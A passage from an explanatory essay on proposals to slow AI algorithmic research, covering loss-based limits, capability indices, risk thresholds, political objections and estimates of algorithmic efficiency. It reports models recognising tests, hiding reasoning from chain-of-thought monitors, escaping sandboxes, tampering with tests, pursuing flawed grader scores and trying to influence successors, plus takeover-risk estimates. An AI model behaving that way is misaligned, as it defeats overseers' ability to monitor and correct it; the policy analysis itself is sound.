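All these measures would affect American companies first, so their effect depends partly on how Chinese developers respond. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers so closely. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and adopt methods that American companies have proved to work. They may also benefit from espionage or smuggled chips. If American progress slowed, they would have fewer new models and methods to copy.

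The AI Futures Project uses the same reasoning to argue that the United States could begin without a treaty. ChinaTalk is more cautious about limits on inputs, and concludes that restricting compute or AI assistance would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason some of the lead would probably remain is that each step in capability requires multiplicatively more compute. If a step needs ten times as much, a company that gives up 90% of its research compute falls back one step, which is far less than losing 90% of its capability.

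The estimate of 13 to 14 months can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe how quickly Chinese companies would progress with no one to follow. They might also invest more in their own research if they saw a chance to take the lead. Even so, the argument seriously weakens the assumption that China gains a month for every month of American delay.

### A common limit on pre-training loss

A limit on results applies whether a company makes its model more capable through better methods or more chips. A METR staff member known as Tenobrus, whom thezvi quotes, prefers a measure of this kind to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

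In his November essay for OpenAI, Pachocki proposes pre-training loss as part of such a measure. He argues that the usual tests go out of date too quickly. Most current tests would say little about GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely exhausted the tests that researchers used for its predecessors. OpenAI has tracked loss throughout, and Pachocki associates particular values with abilities that appeared in the company's models:

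| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| about 0.91 | 40% | Make productive use of written reasoning steps (GPT-4) |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Resolve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

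The percentages again assume natural logarithms. Pachocki doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and developers may not be testing for it. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable in that range, because models will more often recognise that they are in a test.

Pachocki therefore wants developers to reach a safety milestone before they cross the common limit. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one system reads another model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching the milestone, developers would agree on a further limit. He presents this partly as a precaution in case AI soon makes rapid advances in pre-training methods. He attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

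Developers would need comparable measurements before the same limit could apply to all of them. They divide text into tokens in different ways, and longer tokens are usually harder to predict. Suppose one company's tokens average four bytes and its model has a loss of 0.8 per token, while another's average five bytes and its model has a loss of 1.0. Dividing each loss by the bytes per token, and then by the natural logarithm of 2, gives about 0.29 bits per byte for both, so the models predict text equally well even though the second model's loss per token is 25% higher.

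Microsoft has already compared one of its models directly with one of OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Thezvi quotes him explaining that Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and has special access to the test data. Suleyman suggests that other developers should report bits per byte, and says they would need new shared test sets.

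Pachocki admits other weaknesses in using loss to set limits. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also has a floor, at an unknown level, because some of any text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach the floor, a tiny reduction in loss could accompany a large increase in ability, so equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger gains.

### How loss and capability come apart

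In his December reply, Kaplan praised OpenAI for sharing its figures and agreed that loss is useful for research, since developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He mainly objected that loss is a poor basis for a limit because reinforcement learning can raise capability so much on its own.

His clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o (0.902 against 0.904) but scored 149 on Anthropic's capabilities index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. IT之家 reports the same pattern for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

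An agreement among developers not to train any model with a loss below 0.90 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, even though o3 was 12 points more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to provide "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator who sees a very low loss can reasonably infer that the model is capable, but a higher loss is little reassurance that it isn't.

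The evidence is strongest for the years when reasoning models first appeared. Thezvi observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress over that period must have come from post-training. The loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. A loss limit adopted in 2023 would have missed most of the progress up to late 2025, while one adopted now would restrict a method that is again producing large gains. Thezvi also questions whether the lower loss caused the leap in mathematics that Pachocki describes, since many other parts of the models were improving at the same time.

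A limit would also give companies a reason to manipulate the score it relies on. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have an incentive to meet it. Larsen and colleagues give the examples of training a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill gaps in the middle of a text, which might worsen its score on ordinary next-token prediction even though the model had become more capable. A company might have legitimate reasons for such a change, so auditors couldn't always tell evasion from research. Auditors could train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability emerged, but training on some data might worsen the score in a way that is hard to undo.

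Kaplan also worries that honest companies, if they couldn't lower their loss, would probably spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a flawed grader can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended task. Anthropic's recent safety documents give some support to the idea that a stronger pre-trained model is safer. On an automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. According to IT之家, the scores improved as the pre-trained models grew, though Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests. The four models probably differ in their post-training too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

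Pachocki and Kaplan agree that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable. Kaplan accepts that stronger pre-trained models can reason more without writing it down, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He still thinks separate monitoring models can detect specific misbehaviour, such as escaping a restricted computing environment or tampering with a test, if developers make the monitors more capable as the monitored models grow.

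### Limits that combine several measures

Kaplan proposes a combination of measures instead of a single limit on loss. Developers would measure capability after post-training, with an index such as ECI, and test directly whether a model can evade monitoring. They would also track how much AI was speeding up their own research. Outside auditors inside each company would check the results, and the company would wait before using a frontier model internally to build its successor. Under this proposal, o3 would count as more capable than GPT-4.5, and a company couldn't escape the limit by moving an improvement from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

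A capabilities index depends on the tests that go into it, and companies can train for those tests or teach a model to do badly on them. Pachocki's complaint that tests go out of date also applies here. An index that combines many tests can last longer than any one of them, but someone has to keep adding harder ones. Companies would find it harder to manipulate loss by making a model do badly, because deliberately worsening its predictions usually risks damaging the model.

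Amodei also prefers limits on capability to caps on compute. He would let a regulator block the training or use of any model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his idea as a series of checkpoints where a company must show evidence of particular safety properties before it can continue. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. That makes the plan hard to evaluate, because a threshold just above today's best models would restrict companies within months, while a much higher one might not restrict them in time.

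The AI Futures Project would ultimately go further and limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company's work over the coming month would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a threshold. In the group's illustration, a full-speed transition from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The regime would aim to reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group translates this target into a risk of roughly 1% per month for each of three companies.

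The group acknowledges that even this threshold is enormously high. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. The total risk also depends on how long the transition lasts. If the monthly risks are independent, three companies that each incur a 1% risk a month reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months and 66% after three years. The monthly limit would therefore have to be lower for a longer transition, or the slowdown would add to the total risk.

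A risk limit has the advantage that companies could satisfy it in ways other than slowing down. A company might adopt an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer, or withdraw a model from internal use after catching it trying to influence its successor. Neither would help it comply with a limit on compute. But assessors would have to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, under pressure from companies with a lot of money at stake. The group also worries that a hostile government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute rule that applied equally to everyone.

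### A loss limit as a first step

A limit on pre-training loss looks crude beside these alternatives, but developers could adopt it much sooner. Larsen and colleagues favour even a simple version, though they rank it below other pacing measures. Several of the problems Pachocki raises concern them less than him. They think a competent third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. Loss has an unknown floor and a weak connection to real tasks, which makes it hard to decide when a limit should begin. But Larsen and colleagues believe developers should slow down immediately, so they don't need loss to identify the right moment.

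Larsen and colleagues also argue that a limit on loss can be incomplete without being harmful. Companies could keep improving post-training under the limit, but they could do that without it too. Unused pre-training methods would accumulate, but that would make the limit harmful only if the faster progress after it ended outweighed the time gained. An agreement on loss could still do damage if governments and companies treated it as sufficient and abandoned better measures. Larsen and colleagues think it more likely that a working standard would make it easier to add other measures later, and that people would notice flagrant cheating and amend the rules. Pachocki's essay doesn't say who would judge compliance, so developers would have to settle that first.

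Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning is a stronger reason for hesitation, because it implies that an incomplete limit could make models worse. A company that can't improve its pre-trained model might train the existing one much harder against unreliable graders, making it more capable but less trustworthy. Developers could reduce this risk if, from the start, they also limited how capable models can be after post-training, but they would then have to agree on a capabilities index as well as a measure of loss.

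## The case against slowing algorithmic research

Opponents of limits on algorithmic research object for different reasons. Some think AI progress is too valuable to slow. Others might accept a slowdown but doubt that restricting research would produce one. A third group wants governments to target something else, such as the riskiest uses of automated research or the harm done by finished products. The first two objections can conflict, because a limit that didn't slow AI wouldn't delay benefits such as a cure for cancer, though it could still waste money and restrict people's freedom.

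### What slower progress would cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose banning algorithm research. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

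In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that it immediately kills everyone. Building it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would fall to 33%.

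At a 90% risk, expected remaining life is still 140 years, but that average includes a 90% chance that everyone dies at once. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety research reduces the risk over time, and the best delay is usually under ten years. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) and pausing briefly before full deployment. A long ban on algorithmic research would therefore impose most of the delay too early. Calero raises the same objection to pausing well before the critical window.

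Yudkowsky and Soares can accept the arithmetic and still want a ban, because they consider disaster almost certain. Bostrom's model also recommends never launching if the risk is extremely high and safety research does almost nothing to reduce it. Scher and colleagues, who reject even a 10% risk, need a different reply. They could count future generations, whom Bostrom deliberately leaves out, though he notes his earlier finding that very long delays can be best if possible future people count. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't endorse this narrower perspective all things considered. A critic there complained that the calculation assumed away "almost all moral and practical problems". People alive today also have a lot to lose. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, aged 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances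 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Other opponents of a slowdown emphasise more ordinary benefits. Michael Brickman of the Cicero Institute, a think tank, expects AI to make almost everything cheaper, including goods that are now affordable only when made overseas. He also expects it to give every student a personal tutor, whatever their family's income or school district, according to PJ Media's *Tech Leaders and Economists Push Back Against AI Alarmism* (2026). Limits on algorithms would also keep AI more expensive, especially under the MIRI draft, which covers methods for running finished models. Large companies could afford to keep using less efficient models, so schools, small firms and people in poorer countries would probably lose the most.

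Patients would lose too if a slowdown delayed useful medical tools. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026) counts 1,614 medical devices with AI that the US regulator had authorised by June 2026, and cites an estimate that broader use of AI could save $200 billion to $360 billion a year in healthcare. Reviewers judged 43% of the harm to hospitalised Medicare patients preventable, so hospital care could be safer.

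Restrictionists reply that most of these benefits don't require a more capable frontier model. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that people could keep using today's models, which could still transform science and medicine. The savings that Townhall cites come from wider use of AI, and many of its examples are specialised tools, such as one that detects heart attacks from ECGs. The MIRI draft would leave research on such tools legal. Adoption is also slow. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* gives the example of a bank's chatbot that still can't resolve the columnist's problem with a money transfer.

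This reply works well for a delay of a year or two, when companies and hospitals would still be learning to use existing models, but less well for a ban lasting decades. Townhall also mentions OpenAI's case study of general-purpose models in antibiotic discovery, and a ban might prevent discoveries that need better general-purpose models. Existing models also don't make up for the loss of cheaper methods.

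### Doubts that research limits would slow AI

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) starts from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models become more capable mainly because developers train larger ones with more data and compute. Wolajacy concludes that the only fundamental forces driving AI are the long-run improvement in computer chips and the growth of investment, and cites a chart in which progress no longer looks exponential after controlling for the amount invested. On this view, better methods largely follow from scale, because companies with more money and chips run more experiments, so a government that restricted methods but left investment alone would accomplish little.

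Someone who believes this could still fear a general pause. Wolajacy thinks investors are easily frightened and a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of low funding, after which the industry would struggle to regain momentum. Wolajacy also considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. A compute cap would therefore be much more alarming than a ban on new architectures.

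Another reason for doubt is that several teams may be close to the same discovery. If one company stopped looking for a better training method, another would probably find it. Mint's columnist observes that the lead among AI companies changes regularly, that they can hire each other's workers, and that a close follower may find a technique that puts it ahead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar point about countries in *The core misconception that is driving American AI policy*. He argues that American and Chinese developers follow the same approach and use each other's open innovations, so neither has a real technical advantage.

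This objection is strong against a limit on one company or country, but weaker against the MIRI proposal, which would restrict everyone in the participating countries and pressure others to join. Rediscovery would then depend on people working in secret or outside the agreement, probably with fewer colleagues and chips. Even a delay of a few months for each discovery could add up if later methods build on earlier ones. The disagreement is partly about how much progress comes from methods and partly about how well governments could enforce a ban.

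### Governing the riskiest activities instead

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, look for policies that the United States wouldn't regret if the danger proved small. Their report for the Institute for Progress sets five criteria. A policy should:

- apply only to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
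- cost little, or have clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers never arrive
- avoid systematically putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies

A broad ban on algorithmic research meets few of these criteria. It would stop a lot of harmless work, and the losses would be large if the feared acceleration never came. It would also require giving officials wide discretion over science. An international ban does better on the fourth criterion because it would bind reckless companies as well as cautious ones.

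The Institute for Progress instead proposes preparing to redirect work if automated research crosses a danger threshold. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would write guidelines in advance with advice from companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how to move researchers and computing power to other work without ruining the companies. If research crossed a threshold, the government would consider incentives for companies to redirect these resources, some of which could go to defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

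Progress under this plan might still be much faster than it is today. The institute doesn't think the current state of automation justifies redirecting anything yet, but it wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year so that the government can recognise when it does. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* adds that pacing might not do more good than harm, especially if governments implement it badly. It also warns that without a plan, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

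Supporters of restrictions have reason to doubt that a threshold would take effect in time. The institute itself says that automated research could accelerate AI quickly and with little warning, and it leaves open how long policymakers would have to respond. Anyone who thinks the next few advances in capability could be fatal would also find a plan that allows much faster progress far too permissive.

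David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, would rely more on product liability and the companies' own restraint. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he tells Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frighten them. He argues that the companies could face enormous damages if a product enabled a serious cyberattack, and that customers already prefer models that behave predictably.

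Rodriguez replies that competition makes voluntary restraint unreliable. A company that waits may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. More recently, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security, but then released its Astra model even though outside testers couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Liability also applies mainly after damage has occurred, so it offers little protection against a disaster after which nobody could sue.

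### Incumbents and regulators

Sacks also suspects that the leading companies want rules to protect their position. He describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly, accuses them of wanting an antitrust exemption so they can form a cartel, and disputes METR's independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies would struggle to afford compliance and that open models, which compete with Anthropic's, might suffer most. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* links this suspicion to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

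Restrictions on algorithms could strengthen the lead of the companies with the most computing power. A newcomer with few chips needs better methods to compete, as DeepSeek did. If a regulator froze the available methods, those companies would be much harder to overtake.

The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) calls these suspicions natural but notes that governments rightly regulate banks, drug manufacturers and nuclear power. A company may profit from a rule that the public also needs, and how much it profits depends on the rule. Amodei's plan would let the leading companies keep developing AI under supervision, whereas the MIRI ban would stop their frontier research too, though they could still profit from existing models. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against Amodei than against Yudkowsky and Soares.

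Officials might abuse their powers even if companies didn't influence them. Under the MIRI draft, they would have to decide whether a new method "significantly" raises capability, and they could use that judgement to favour an ally or punish a critic. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about its own proposed limit on risk. The MIRI draft's mutual vetoes and the 30-day expiry of emergency changes offer some protection, but neither would help a researcher whom both governments wanted to silence.

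### Surveillance under a lasting ban

Some critics fear that an indefinite ban would eventually require a worldwide police state. If a compute cap had to keep falling, inspectors would in time have to monitor private homes as well as data centres. Fully enforcing a ban on the research itself would also mean watching people, because researchers can develop ideas in a conversation or a private notebook.

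Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that restricting research early reduces the need for surveillance later, because governments can leave ordinary computers alone as long as powerful AI requires thousands of specialised chips. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect perfect compliance.

How intrusive the ban became would depend on how much cheating its supporters could tolerate. Governments have kept human reproductive cloning rare without monitoring every biologist. But the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons. Some restrictionists think a single successful violation could end humanity, and they would find it hard to settle for ordinary policing, especially over several decades.

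### The administration's argument about China

President Trump rejects a slowdown mainly because he thinks the United States would lose ground to China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, and the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reported that he also thinks winning would help address the technology's risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason and wanted companies to take the lead in making AI safer, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reported that Sacks told CBS China would "race ahead" if the United States paused all development.

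The argument depends on the winner gaining a lasting advantage, which Marcus does not expect. He compares AI to cars and software, which China and the United States both make, and expects each country to serve its own customers. Either government could exclude the other's systems from its hospitals and armed forces. The comparison is persuasive for chatbots, but less so if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because a small lead could then grow into a large one. Marcus was also writing in December 2025, before most of the recent acceleration.

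An agreement is also harder to reach if governments believe that winning the race would be decisive. In a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, a larger advantage for the winner leaves fewer situations where both sides would rationally agree to stop. The model treats the harm from losing control of AI separately, and that harm can outweigh the value of winning. If both governments feared losing control enough, they could prefer a mutual pause even while remaining rivals. Restrictionists also dispute how far a slowdown would set a country back, and ChinaTalk suggests that the United States could probably slow down and keep some of its lead.

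### The politics of different kinds of pacing

Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, opposes a pause but wants governments to prepare for pacing. In March, Leicht (2026) called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". By November he doubted that competition with China would still stop Congress or the White House from acting alone. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) predicts that fast progress or repeated accidents will eventually frighten politicians. Without a careful plan, they might close one or two laboratories, ban new models, or tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is now illegal.

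Leicht distinguishes three kinds of pacing with different political prospects. One kind, input limits, would reduce the resources that companies devote to better AI. These limits are popular because they seem easy to measure and agree on, and they can appeal even to people who dislike safety regulation. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers, and Leicht sees a similar idea in Sacks's remarks about building good products instead of pursuing self-improvement. But companies could easily game these limits.

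Safety gates require companies to meet a standard before developing AI further. These gates would presumably face more resistance from people who want extra time but don't want the government to tell companies how to build models. Speed limits restrict how much progress companies may make in a given period. These limits would cover rapid self-improvement whatever method produced it, but a regulator would need a reliable measure of progress. Leicht thinks a sustainable policy would combine all three in sequence.

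A ban on algorithmic research has few of the political advantages of an input limit. Officials can't count ideas the way they count chips, and companies that give up research can't sell it the way they can sell spare computing power. Leicht nevertheless thinks supporters of rapid progress have a reason to accept some pacing, because the government may take full control of the industry if AI advances so fast that the public panics. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he predicted that politicians would stay fairly quiet until after the November midterm elections and then feel they had to act before the next ones. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, though it is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreement.

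## How much of AI progress comes from algorithms

Limiting algorithm research can slow AI only by preventing progress that better algorithms would have brought. Researchers have tried to measure that progress since the early days of deep learning, and their estimates range from less than 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year. Much of the spread exists because they measure different things.

### How researchers estimate efficiency

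Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by holding capability constant and seeing how much less compute later developers need to reach it. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* likens this to adjusting for inflation, since the same amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, halved about every 17 months, a gain of roughly 1.6-fold a year. Progress was faster in translation, where the transformer beat an older system three years later with 61 times less compute, a gain of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI also retrained OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, and surpassed the original three months later with a fifth of the compute. Estimates from the months after a breakthrough tend to be high, because developers often use a lot of compute to reach a new ability and then quickly find ways to reproduce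 it with less.

The standard historical estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a nearly threefold improvement each year. The estimated range of 5 to 14 months implies a yearly improvement of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. The researchers used more than 200 model evaluations to fit a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of training text, and added terms for the date to account for better methods. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress over the period than better methods did. The data cover only pre-training and end before reasoning models appeared.

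*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores instead, so its estimate includes post-training. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore put models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(s × (K − D))

K is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

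The next step is to separate the effect of compute from everything else. A simple way is to fit

K = a + b × ln(training compute) + c × (years elapsed)

Here b is the benefit of more compute and c is the yearly gain at fixed compute, so the yearly efficiency factor is e^(c/b). For illustration, if b were 0.173 and c were 0.31, the factor would be about 6. If compute also grew fourfold a year, capability would rise by the observed 0.55 units a year. In its own statistical analysis of frontier models, Epoch AI found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

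That sixfold rate is an average over a period when progress was uneven. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, as it had before. The estimate also depends on how much compute companies used, which most keep secret. Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated the compute used for Claude. If such errors have grown over time, efficiency has risen faster than the estimate suggests, but a constant factor of error wouldn't affect the growth rate.

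### Catching up with an earlier model

The range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year describes catch-up progress among models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The analysis combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it tracks the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold.

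The results for individual levels range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Many people believe their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, which would make later models look efficient by comparison. But when the analyst removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell only to 44-fold. The critic accepted that the two models weren't the main cause but still considered the drop in the average significant.

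Other problems are harder to correct for. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks. Reasoning models do some of their work when they answer, so training compute leaves out part of the compute they need. The analyst's best guess for the coming year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between twofold and 200-fold. The critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold for one capability level, although he expected that measure to overstate real catch-up progress. Both thought threefold was too low.

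The catch-up rate matters more for the small, unmonitored clusters that worry MIRI, because it measures how little compute someone needs to reproduce an existing capability. It is a weaker guide to how quickly the leading models improve, because the company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

### Dividing progress between methods and compute

If methods multiply effective compute by six each year and larger training runs multiply it by four, the total grows 24-fold. The usual way to divide the credit is to compare logarithms:

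ln 6 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 4) = 1.79 ÷ 3.18 ≈ 56%

By this calculation, methods account for slightly more than half of the growth. The fourfold figure is an assumption, and the current rate is hard to establish because companies rarely disclose their training runs. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* puts the increase in the world's AI computing capacity at 1,000-fold between the beginning of 2022 and spring 2026, which is nearly fivefold a year. Replacing four with five lowers the share from methods to 53%. But total capacity also includes chips that serve customers and run experiments, so individual training runs may have grown at quite a different rate.

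| Yearly growth in training compute | Share from methods, if they add 3-fold a year | Share from methods, if they add 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 61% | 72% |
| 4-fold | 44% | 56% |
| 5-fold | 41% | 53% |

These shares rest on the assumption that the two factors are separable, meaning that a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same amount at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which this assumption fails, where a mixture-of-experts model might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

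Suppose a developer adopts the mixture-of-experts design while moving from the smaller run to the larger. Effective compute rises 400,000-fold. The added compute alone would have raised it 100,000-fold, and the design alone, at the old scale, only 1.1-fold. Those two effects multiply to 110,000, so the remaining factor of about 3.6 comes from making both changes together. If an analyst credits that factor to methods, methods account for 11% of the growth on a log scale. If the analyst credits it to compute, methods account for less than 1%. More data could not settle which division is right, because the factor depends on both changes.

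### How much of the gain depended on scale

Earlier work by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implied that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested separability directly by trying to reproduce that figure by adding up the benefits of known improvements.

They first ran ablations, removing an improvement from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. At small scale, the important innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. A survey of the literature suggested that other innovations added less than another tenfold. The total was therefore under 100-fold, which left a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

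Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and transformers with different amounts of compute. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, while most of the other innovations they examined had little effect on this rate. By extrapolating the transformer's advantage to larger runs and adding estimates from the literature, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

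A small difference in the rate of improvement can produce a large gain at scale. Suppose that the reducible part of each model's loss, the part that training could in principle remove, falls as a power of compute:

LSTM: p × C^(−u)
Transformer: q × C^(−v)

If v is larger than u, the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer grows faster than the transformer's own compute. The transformer's efficiency advantage is proportional to C^(v/u − 1). If v were 20% larger than u, for example, a run with 1,000 times the compute would have an advantage about four times as large. An ablation on a small model would show almost none of this advantage.

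The result suggests that methods improved small models much more slowly than the headline rate. A gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years is less than 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would be more than a decade before a run of 10²² operations could match what a run of 10²⁴ achieves now, compared with two and a half years at sixfold a year, so MIRI's thresholds would last much longer.

But the catch-up figures show small models improving very quickly. Both findings can be true, because Gundlach and colleagues studied pre-training methods up to 2023, while the catch-up analysis used benchmark scores from later models. Those models benefited from reinforcement learning and from training data written by larger models. Someone with a small cluster today can use all of these methods, so the slow historical rate is only weak evidence that small models will improve slowly over the next few years.

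Davidson also doubts that scale dependence matters as much for AI companies' current internal estimates. He guesses that companies measure progress every few months, comparing new methods with fairly recent ones at a similar scale. Compute grows little in that time, so little of the measured gain would come from larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues examined a period in which training runs grew by many orders of magnitude. Davidson's argument is sensible but depends on his guess about company practice, and he asks the companies to publish the measurements that would test it.

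### Better data as a hidden cause

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by measuring the progress that compute doesn't explain, so their estimates also include improvements in data. Some of these improvements are new methods, such as a better filter for removing junk from web pages. Others are closer to purchases, as when a company pays thousands of specialists to write difficult problems. The company may get a more capable model this way without discovering anything about how to train one.

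Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, illustrates the difficulty. Microsoft trained it heavily on synthetic text written by other models. It scores 130.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 125.8 for the original GPT-4, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. An analyst who looked only at Phi-4's training run would record a large gain in efficiency. But some of that gain came from the compute other developers used to train the models that wrote the text, and from the compute used to generate it.

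Changing the training data can also improve a benchmark score, or the pre-training loss, without making a model much better in general. Pachocki warns in a footnote to OpenAI's essay that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. On OpenAI's current test set, adding code to the training data could lower the loss without any change to the architecture.

If much of the measured gain comes from data, a ban on new architectures and training procedures would slow AI less than one would expect from the sixfold rate. Companies could still improve their data by buying expert work or generating more text with existing models. A restriction would have to cover data preparation too, as the MIRI draft does for large training runs. Inspectors would then have to distinguish forbidden improvements from ordinary purchases.

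### What the companies' scientists think drives progress

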